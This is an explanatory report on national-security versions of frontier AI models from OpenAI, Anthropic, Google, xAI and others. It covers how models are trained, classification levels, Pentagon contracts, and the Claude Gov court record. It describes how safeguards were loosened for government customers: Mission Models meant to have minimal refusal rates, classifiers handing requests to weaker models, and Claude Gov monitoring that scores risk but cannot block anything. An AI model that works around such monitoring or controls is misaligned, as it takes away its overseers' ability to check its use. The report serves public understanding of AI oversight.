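# Custom AI models for national security: what the labs offer and how the models are made

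## What does it mean to tailor an AI model for a government?

Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also supply defence and intelligence agencies with versions that the public cannot use. The best-documented customers are the US intelligence agencies and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. "Tailored model" is a convenient name for any such version, whatever the company changed.

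The companies usually don't specify this either. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, its programme for public-sector customers, it listed "Custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis" among the offerings but did not explain what was custom about them. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) reports that the models refuse less when a user shows them classified material and handle defence documents and certain languages better, but it does not explain how Anthropic achieved these results. OpenAI's phrase could describe either a model that the company had retrained at great expense or the ordinary public model running on a different server with different instructions. Telling these cases apart requires a rough idea of how a language model is made and what lies between it and the user.

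### How a language model is made

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The weights stay fixed after training, so conversations do not change them. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, the product has normally added stored text to the model's input.

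Frontier labs disclose little about their training runs, so open projects give the clearest view of the stages. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its data, code and intermediate results in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes, or two bytes each. The team started from an untrained network and ran three stages:

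- Pretraining had the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, and so does most of the computing bill.
- Mid-training continued the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, and stretched the amount of text the model can take in at once.
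- Post-training took 13.3 days. The team trained separate copies of the model in five areas, among them search and tool use, by rewarding successful attempts. It then merged the copies into one model and finished with further training on worked demonstrations.

Pretraining also dominates in other models, though the proportions vary. *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open family, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the same order for a commercial model, in much less detail. Pretraining comes first, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to produce an assistant with the values the company wants. A model learns most of its behavior toward users in post-training, including when to refuse a request.

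Each stage of training starts from a saved copy of the weights the previous stage produced, so a lab that wants a special version does not need to start again. It can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Training from scratch would mean repeating pretraining from random weights, at roughly the full cost. Other methods fall between these two, but all of these approaches produce a different set of weights.

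### What surrounds the model in use

People outside a laboratory only use a model's weights as part of a larger system. The company or agency that runs the model starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions about who the users are and how to answer them. It may also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Separate, usually smaller programs called classifiers score the model's inputs and outputs and can block either. A usage policy sets the contract terms that limit what a customer may do.

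These layers can change a model's behaviour a good deal without any training. While testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by rewriting its public chatbot's system prompt, and left retraining for later releases.

People easily confuse document retrieval with training. In retrieval, software searches a library of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model uses the passages to answer but retains nothing from them afterward. Training on the same documents would store some of their content in the model's weights, where it would remain.

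The difference between retrieval and training matters greatly to an intelligence agency. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. With retrieval, her assistant can search only the library that her clearance covers. If she asks about secret sources in China, she gets no useful answer, because the library holds no such reports and the model was not trained on any. If the agency had trained the model on all its files, anyone able to query it might be able to extract any of them, and it would be very hard to enforce the rule that people see only what they need to know. Until 2026, the Pentagon let language models read classified data but not train on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Plans to change that were still under discussion when the article appeared in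 March.

### How secret the material is

The US government classifies information by how much harm a leak would do, and the classification determines which computers may hold it. Under the executive order on classification, published by the Information Security Oversight Office, officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave".

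A large category below these is sensitive but not classified. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as unclassified information that laws, regulations or government-wide policies require agencies to protect.

For cloud computing the Pentagon has its own scale, the Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which writes the department's technical security rules, describes them:

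| Level | What the cloud may hold |
|---|---|
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| Impact Level 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

An agency may put less sensitive data on a higher-level cloud but, as the Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) warns, not more sensitive data on a lower-level one. At all three levels, DISA requires the system's administrators to be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", a rule that limits which of a lab's employees could work on it. The scale stops at Secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with Claude Gov as saying that the models can run in top-secret environments, which would put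 them above the scale. ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on the military's internal portal GenAI.mil, is at Impact Level 5, Military Times reports, so it handles no classified material.

An Impact Level 6 cloud must either stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. Some systems go further and are air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that to move data in or out, someone has to copy it onto a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carry it across. New weights, an updated classifier, and any usage records the lab hoped to see would have to be moved the same way.

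### Five things a lab can change

A hypothetical case shows how these pieces combine. An analyst at a US military command has a two-page cable, marked Secret, in which an embassy reports that a militia is trying to buy a chemical used to make nerve agents. The cable is full of official abbreviations and quotes its source in a regional dialect. She wants a summary, but she can't use the public version of a chatbot because ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to anything not accredited for such material.

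The simplest remedy is to change where the model runs. If the lab or a cloud company installs the ordinary model on an accredited Secret network, the analyst can lawfully paste in her cable. She then gets the same summary or refusal that the public version would have given. Much government tailoring is of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) announced a "new tailored version of ChatGPT", but the model was GPT-4o, then the company's flagship for all users. The new feature was that an agency could run the product in its own section of Microsoft's cloud. Claude came to the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which, as German recounts, Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the software platform and the hosting.

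The next level of tailoring is the product around the model. The lab, or a contractor, could write a system prompt explaining that the users hold clearances and that classified markings are normal here. If the public version had refused to summarize the cable because it looked like a leak, that prompt might be enough to fix the problem. Retrieval could add a glossary of the abbreviations and last month's reports on the same militia, which would make the summary better informed than anything the model could write alone. None of this changes the weights, and a product called "custom" may involve only this kind of tailoring. For example, the "custom GPTs" that Military Times lists among ChatGPT Mil's features are assistants that users set up for themselves with saved instructions and files.

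Tailoring can also involve the classifiers and monitoring around a model. Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, runs with classifiers that react to chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and a flagged request can pass to an older and weaker model. If the analyst's cable describes a plot to obtain nerve-agent ingredients, the summary might come from the weaker model or not come at all. If the lab loosens the classifier for this customer, the stronger model handles the request. Commercial buyers can ask for something similar: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* invites security and life-science teams to apply for adjusted safeguards. Under the terms on the same page, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is hard to see how that would work on a network the company cannot reach, where a lab has to either give up seeing what users do or put its own cleared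 staff inside. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes how the company chose to stay involved. It runs and updates its own classifiers, confines the models to the cloud, and has staff with security clearances involved.

Contract terms, by contrast, don't themselves change what the model outputs. Suppose the cable names an American citizen as a middleman, and the analyst asks the system to trace him through location data that the government bought from a broker. The model may be able to help. OpenAI has published contract wording that permits "all lawful purposes" but excludes deliberately tracking US persons, including with purchased data, so the request would breach that agreement. The breach would have consequences only if a classifier or a person noticed it. The company's last resort is to end the contract. OpenAI also claimed that other labs had reduced their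 technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, but it competes with those labs and made the claim while defending its own deal.

Finally, the lab could change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on thousands of cables (real ones if the government allowed it, imitations if not) and on text in the dialect. The model would then read the abbreviations without a glossary and understand idioms that the public version misses. The lab could also train the model not to refuse documents with classified markings. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish much of this from the effect of a good system prompt and a large set of reference documents. Fewer refusals, for example, could come from the prompt, a looser classifier or new weights. Better command of a dialect is stronger evidence of fine-tuning, because a prompt can hardly teach a language, though giving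 the model a dictionary to consult might help.

Only a change to the weights makes it a different model. This is partly a matter of definition, but Anthropic's product line shows why the definition is useful. Fable 5 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went at first only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic states that the two have "the same underlying model weights" and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes two configurations of one model. A separate name and restricted access therefore do not establish that a lab has trained a new model.

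The other four changes can also have large effects. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept handing the work to that model. For a customer with a security problem, that gap matters far more than whether the two products share the same weights. Still, changes to the weights differ from the others in how they affect testing. A lab can remove a classifier or rewrite a prompt in an afternoon and reverse the change the next day, and its tests of the underlying model still apply. But once it retrains the weights, those tests no longer describe the model, and every copy of the new weights includes the change.

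Press coverage rarely distinguishes changes to the model itself from other kinds of tailoring. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government "custom variants", but the features it describes are document work, chats, files and the isolation of government data, which are part of the product or concern where it runs. In February 2026 the Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had lifted some of its standard user restrictions for the military's unclassified network and kept others. The lifted restrictions could have been policy clauses, classifier settings or refusals trained into the weights, and only removing trained refusals would have required a new model.

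## Which labs offer such models, and what do they say about them?

Since 2024, six American companies have publicly offered language models tailored for national security work: Microsoft, Scale AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They are fairly open about where a model runs and which features come with it, but say almost nothing about its weights. The exception is Scale AI, which announced in 2024 that it had fine-tuned an existing model on military material. Anthropic promised the Pentagon prototypes fine-tuned on the Pentagon's data. OpenAI and xAI advertise "custom models" without defining the term.

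| Product | Supplier and date | Changes that the supplier or the Pentagon describes | Different weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on an isolated cloud | Microsoft, May 2024 | Where the model runs | No sign of it |
| Defense Llama | Scale AI, November 2024 | Weights | Yes: a fine-tuned Llama 3 |
| ChatGPT Gov | OpenAI, January 2025 | Where the model runs | No: the public GPT-4o |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic, June 2025 | Fewer refusals and better skills, by an unstated method | Not stated |
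| "Custom models for national security" | OpenAI, June 2025 | None specified | Not stated |
| "Custom models for national security" | xAI, July 2025 | None specified | Not stated |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Google, December 2025 | Where the model runs; document retrieval and web search | Not stated |
| Models for vetted government cyber defenders | OpenAI, April 2026 | Fewer guardrails, by an unstated method | Not stated |
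| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI, August 2026 | Where the model runs; the product around it; contract terms | Not stated |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | xAI, August 2026 | Where the model runs; the product around it | Not stated |

### How the bans came off

OpenAI's terms of service explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google dropped a similar rule a year later. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that the rule barred Google from using AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google had adopted it in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of downloadable models, also ruled out military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national security agencies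 and their contractors.

Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that OpenAI was courting defence customers that October while still prohibiting the use of its technology for weapons.

The old ban also did not stop all military access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology and sold access through Azure, its cloud service, under its own policies. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI employees have since revealed that the Pentagon reached OpenAI's models this way in 2023, when OpenAI itself still forbade military use. Customers who buy a lab's models through a reseller may have agreed to different terms, so the lab's own usage policy may not bind them.

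### Two early products, made in opposite ways

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on a cloud cut off from the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. Microsoft described the model as static: it could read the files analysts gave it but would not learn from them. This changed where the model ran, and nothing in Microsoft's description implies that its weights were changed.

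That November, Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and called the result Defense Llama. Scale could do this with its own staff because Meta lets people download Llama's weights. Fine-tuning GPT-4 or Claude requires the developer's cooperation, which is one reason outsiders know so little about how those models are modified.

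Scale has since shifted its marketing toward the software around a model. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* promotes Donovan, a platform that the company says works with any model, and agents (programs that carry out tasks with a model's help) "trained on your data and doctrine". It does not mention Defense Llama. The word "trained" is ambiguous here. If the platform works with any model, much of the customisation presumably lies in instructions and retrieved documents. Scale may still fine-tune models for some customers, but the page gives no example.

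### OpenAI's first government products

ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, let agencies run the public version of GPT-4o in their own sections of Microsoft's cloud, with their own staff responsible for security and compliance. It came with an administrator's console and much the same features as ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. OpenAI applied its usual usage policies. The company was also considering extending the service to Microsoft's classified cloud regions.

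Before a tailored product was available, more than 90,000 users at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had already sent 18 million messages through ChatGPT since the start of 2024, by OpenAI's count. Agencies have since kept using the ordinary business product, ChatGPT Enterprise. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through it in August 2026, by which time it had authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services.

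In June 2025 OpenAI brought this work together under the name OpenAI for Government and added an offer of custom models "on a limited basis". The announcement listed custom models separately from access to OpenAI's most capable models "within secure and compliant environments", such as ChatGPT Gov. The separate listings are a small clue that "custom" means more than running a model on a secure server, but they don't show what else is changed.

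The first contract under the new programme was a pilot, capped at $200 million, with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). OpenAI described its purpose in administrative terms: health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and cyber defence. All uses had to comply with OpenAI's policies.

### The four Pentagon awards of 2025

In July, CDAO (2025) presented the OpenAI deal as one of four awards, with the others going to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, so the Pentagon may spend at most $800 million in total.

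The companies described their awards differently. Anthropic said it would identify where its technology would help most and then develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". No other lab in the group has said as plainly that it intends to change a model's weights for the military, but Anthropic has not announced that it delivered any such prototype. In its announcement of the award, Anthropic also called the Claude Gov models, which intelligence agencies were already using, "custom built", a phrase that could describe several kinds of change.

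xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, offered the government its commercial products, including Grok 4, and listed "custom models for national security" separately among capabilities reserved for government customers. According to Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies*, the company would design these for specific national security and research customers and would also supply models that could run in classified settings. xAI did not explain whether it would fine-tune Grok or train something new. Google spoke only of "advanced AI solutions" and of spreading AI agents through the department.

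The contracts stayed secret for a year. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. The deals cover much more than access to software. The Pentagon may give the labs briefings on military operations and threats, and test questions drawn from military work. The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. The labs' engineers and policy staff also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

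In all four contracts, the Pentagon hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Intercept quotes Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, as saying that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts' wording shows close collaboration but doesn't establish that each lab now has a separate military model, because "refinement" can mean either fine-tuning or a better system prompt. A lab could also use the military's test questions to find weaknesses and fix them in its next general model, so the public would get the improvement too. Later versions of the contracts require the companies to deliver more items, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

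### Three chatbots on one portal

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified AI work, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only model. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* calls Gemini for Government a "specialized version" of the Google product. The specialisation the Department of War describes is outside the model itself: approval for controlled unclassified information, document retrieval, and a link to Google Search meant to reduce invented answers.

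BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some users complained that Google search results, included by default, could contaminate answers that should be based on military documents. It also repeats a defence official's description of the portal as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". That official evidently did not regard Gemini for Government as a new model.

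The department has still claimed large savings. It testified to Congress in May 2026, according to Military Times, that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a full set of orders for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. The job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. According to the Pentagon's chronology, Gemini was then the only chatbot on the portal, so the department credits this result to a product that neither it nor Google has described as retrained.

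One report describes a deeper change. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and "even removed some model-level restrictions". If that is right, the military's Gemini and Grok refuse less than the public versions. "Model-level" suggests that the restrictions were refusals trained into the models, and removing those would mean new weights, but a journalist might equally use the term for a filter or an instruction in the system prompt. Neither company has explained which restrictions, if any, it removed.

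Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil took much longer than the Pentagon had planned, and press reports conflicted on whether it was there. In December 2025 the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* set a target of early 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that Grok would go live that month. In February MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* counted Grok as the second model on the platform, while BGR could not confirm that it was there. On 31 August Nextgov/FCW's report on ChatGPT said officials had still not announced Grok's deployment.

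The Department of War's own release settles the matter by announcing that it had launched Grok for Government on GenAI.mil "today", the same day as ChatGPT Mil. Nextgov/FCW had written its article before that day's announcements. Officials told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that staff could already use both, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* confirmed this the next day. MeriTalk had probably mistaken Hegseth's January promise for the launch itself.

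The release names the supplier as Starshield AI. Starshield is a SpaceX brand for government customers, and SpaceX had absorbed xAI earlier in the year. The release lists features of the product around the model, including three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces, persistent projects, and "playbooks" that staff can reuse. The December plan had also promised live information from X, Elon Musk's social network, but the August release doesn't mention this.

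Claude is not on the portal. Officials said in 2025 that it would be added, but a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan. No fourth chatbot appears to have been added since August.

GenAI.mil covers only unclassified use. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that host other companies' models, so the eight agreements may not produce eight tailored models.

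*Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) gives the destinations as Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. The published scale ends at Level 6, so "Level 7" presumably refers to networks above Secret. On 30 June the head of CDAO, Cameron Stanley, said that GenAI.mil itself might move to higher classification levels (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

### "Separate from the commercial model"

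Of the three products, ChatGPT Mil has the name that most suggests a separate model, and one quotation has encouraged that idea. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, an unnamed defence official describes it as "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model".

The official was explaining why staff cannot put controlled unclassified information into a commercial service. Just before the famous sentence, the official said, "We have to build it in a separate sort of environment." If OpenAI copied the weights behind the public ChatGPT onto a government server and cut every link between the two systems, nothing a soldier typed would reach the commercial service. The official's description would be accurate even though the two models were identical.

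Other details support this. A former defence official who had worked on such tests told Nextgov/FCW that preparing a model for the portal involves finding the computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, assembling the data that the model will draw on, and anticipating the requests. The official did not mention training. DISA builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. This work is slow, which could explain the gap between the project's start in February 2026 and the launch at the end of August.

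ChatGPT Mil most likely runs a commercial OpenAI model in a government cloud, though neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has confirmed this. Albergotti reported in February that OpenAI was offering the military "the same ChatGPT that non-military users can access", with its standard guardrails, so it might still refuse some requests. In its release on the finished product, the Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience". But it did not name the model, and OpenAI could have altered the weights in the six months between Albergotti's article and the launch.

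OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises "a custom version of ChatGPT" that supports all lawful uses and has safeguards "at the model and platform level". This wording leaves open whether the model itself is custom. ChatGPT is a product, and a custom version of a product can contain a standard model. OpenAI's public models also have safeguards at both levels. Supporting all lawful uses is a change, however, since a year earlier OpenAI had held ChatGPT Gov to its ordinary usage policies.

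OpenAI says it will not use the military's data to train its "public or commercial models". Some coverage describes a broader promise. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the service will not use the data to train its models, without that qualification. OpenAI's wording does not cover a model built only for the government, so the company could train one on GenAI.mil data without breaking its promise, though there is no evidence that it is doing so.

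### What OpenAI has disclosed about its custom models

OpenAI has published very little about its custom national security models since the single line about them in June 2025. When it defended its classified agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, it said it was not providing "guardrails-off" models or models without safety training, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. That statement could fit anything from the public model to one that OpenAI has retrained to refuse much less.

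In April OpenAI acknowledged that some government users get a more permissive model. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted defenders in federal, state and local government, who receive "special versions of OpenAI's models with fewer guardrails". These are tailored models in the broad sense, but they were not made specifically for national security agencies, since the programme also serves companies and independent researchers.

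The most informative document is a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that came out through The Intercept's lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the items OpenAI must deliver include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", but does not specify which requests they should accept. Such models would appeal to a military customer because the consumer version of ChatGPT can refuse military tasks, as it did when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

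OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the department had proposed the wording, the company had rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. Before those denials, a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the same lawyer told the news outlet to disregard the confirmation, and some days afterwards said that the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003, but outsiders cannot check what the expanded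 version contained without the final text.

So although the "minimal refusal rates" clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, it is poor evidence of what the Pentagon got. The evidence that Mission Models exist is stronger. Both denials concern the phrase about refusals, and neither contradicts the statement that OpenAI was to test and refine models under that name. The heading "Mission Models" also appears in the agreement for classified networks that OpenAI signed on 27 February, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it.

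Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". That reading goes somewhat further than the wording requires. A model that seldom refuses could still run behind classifiers that block particular requests, and OpenAI says it keeps control of such classifiers under the classified agreement. But the contract defines a class of models by their purpose and by how rarely they refuse, which implies a difference beyond which servers they run on. This is the closest thing to public evidence that OpenAI's military work involves a model that behaves differently from the commercial one. The technique is unknown, and either retraining or a rewritten system prompt would fit the description.

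### France and China

Other governments face the same choice between hosting a model and changing it. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company, that gives the armed services and several public research bodies access to its models and software. The ministry emphasized running these tools on French infrastructure, supervised by its own defence AI agency. This arrangement customizes where the models run, with national independence as an added motive. Mistral also releases the weights of many of its models, so the ministry's engineers could fine-tune some of them without giving the company military data.

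The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that researchers built without a supplier. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had based it on Llama 2, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade this use and Meta called it unauthorised, but the company could not withdraw weights that anyone could download. The researchers published a paper that names the base model and gives roughly how much data they fine-tuned it on, while OpenAI and xAI have published neither detail about the "custom models" they advertise.

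## What is Claude Gov, and how does it differ from the public Claude?

Claude Gov is a set of Claude models that Anthropic made for US agencies doing classified work. Anthropic says they decline fewer requests than the public Claude. The safeguards running alongside them cannot block anything, and the contract terms permit work that ordinary customers may not do, including offensive cyber operations. More is publicly known about Claude Gov than about any other lab's national security model, mainly because Anthropic sued the Department of War in March 2026 and had to describe its product to the courts.

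### What Anthropic announced

The Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025, on platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June, describing them as "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". It said that top-level security agencies already had them and that access was limited to people who work in classified environments. It suggested uses ranging from strategic planning to threat assessment.

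Anthropic claimed that Claude Gov refuses less when a user gives it classified information, understands intelligence and defence documents better, is more proficient in languages and dialects important to security agencies, and interprets cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis. The company also claimed to have tested Claude Gov for safety as rigorously as its other models. The announcement contains no test scores and doesn't name the languages, so readers cannot judge how large the improvements are.

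Three of the claims are about the model's skill, while the one about refusals is about what it is willing to do. Refusing to work with a document marked Secret makes sense when the document may be a leak, but it makes the model useless for most of a cleared analyst's work.

Anthropic's later descriptions are broader. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California lawsuit, describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" several kinds of request that the company prohibits for civilians, including those involving military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. Anthropic may have loosened the models after June 2025, but more likely the announcement mentioned only the least controversial example. By 2026 the company was answering a department that called it an obstacle, so it had good reason to stress how accommodating it had been.

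Anthropic's chief executive also called the company the first frontier AI developer to provide custom models to national security customers (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The claim is defensible. Scale AI announced Defense Llama four months before the Department of War began using Claude Gov, but Scale had adapted Meta's model and does not build frontier models itself.

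The complaint cites press reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, has since called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department had blacklisted Anthropic in the dispute over contract terms, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The details about Claude Gov in the court papers therefore mostly describe a product that the Pentagon has been removing. Anthropic's announcement did not name the agencies that used Claude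 Gov, so it is unclear which agencies outside the department still use it.

### Similar names for different products

Claude Gov is easy to confuse with Claude for Government, another Anthropic product, which serves ordinary government offices. BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) describes an October agreement that offers Claude for Government at a discount to federal, state and local bodies, with authorised environments for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic says the product's weekly users have grown about eightfold since February 2026, but this figure does not measure use of Claude Gov.

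Even the California court seems to have confused Claude Gov with Claude for Government. Its order says an August 2025 agreement brought "Claude Gov" to all three branches of the federal government. BusinessToday lists the products in the earlier one-dollar offer as Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, which makes more sense because Anthropic had restricted Claude Gov to classified environments just two months earlier.

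The prototypes that Anthropic promised the Pentagon in July 2025, which were to be fine-tuned on the department's own data, were also a separate project. The Pentagon had already been using Claude Gov for four months when it made the award for them, so Claude Gov cannot have come out of that award. The complaint describes the work under the award as "scoping" possible uses, with a prototype to come "eventually". The department has since cancelled the award, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington.

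### How far to trust the court record

The most useful source on how Claude Gov works is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. A summary judgment decides a case without a trial because the two sides do not genuinely disagree about the facts that matter. Lin described the facts in her account as undisputed "except where noted".

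This does not mean that she or an independent expert examined the models. Most of the technical details come from one declaration filed on the side of Anthropic, which had a lot to gain from the case. The declaration appears to be by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, whom Nextgov/FCW quoted at the launch.

On the other hand, the department used Claude Gov on its own systems and had a strong motive to contradict the declaration. If Anthropic had been able to watch or control the models there, the government's lawyers would have wanted to prove it. They did not contest those points, which is good evidence that the declaration is right about them. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic trained the models, because the department could not observe the training directly.

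### Three layers of protection

Lin listed three layers of protection on the commercial Claude and wrote that "some" of them also exist on Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Standing of the Claude Gov facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions | Fewer refusals; the rest is unclear | Anthropic's own claim |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene | Undisputed |
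| Usage policy | Standard terms | Fewer restrictions, with two uses always barred | Undisputed |

Alignment training is the least documented layer. Lin described it for Claude in general but did not say how Claude Gov's training differs. Anthropic's complaint calls the version for classified networks "custom fine-tuned". Its appeal brief claims that Claude Gov models have "different safety guardrails" and are "trained for superior handling of classified materials". For support, the brief cites the part of its appendix that apparently reproduces the June 2025 announcement, which doesn't mention training. Anthropic may have told its lawyers about the training, or the lawyers may have paraphrased the announcement loosely.

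The clearest difference is in the real-time safeguards. The commercial service can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov has only what Lin called a "limited monitoring safeguard", which scores prompts for how risky they look and records the scores. It can't stop a request or change the answer. Anthropic has no access to the scores. Lin did not identify who does, though presumably the agency or the contractor running the platform could read them. According to the appeal brief, Anthropic also cannot operate or access any classifiers or "probes" (programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble) on a partner's platform.

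This partly supports OpenAI's accusation that its competitors had reduced their technical safeguards for such customers, since the reduction is now undisputed in Claude Gov's case.

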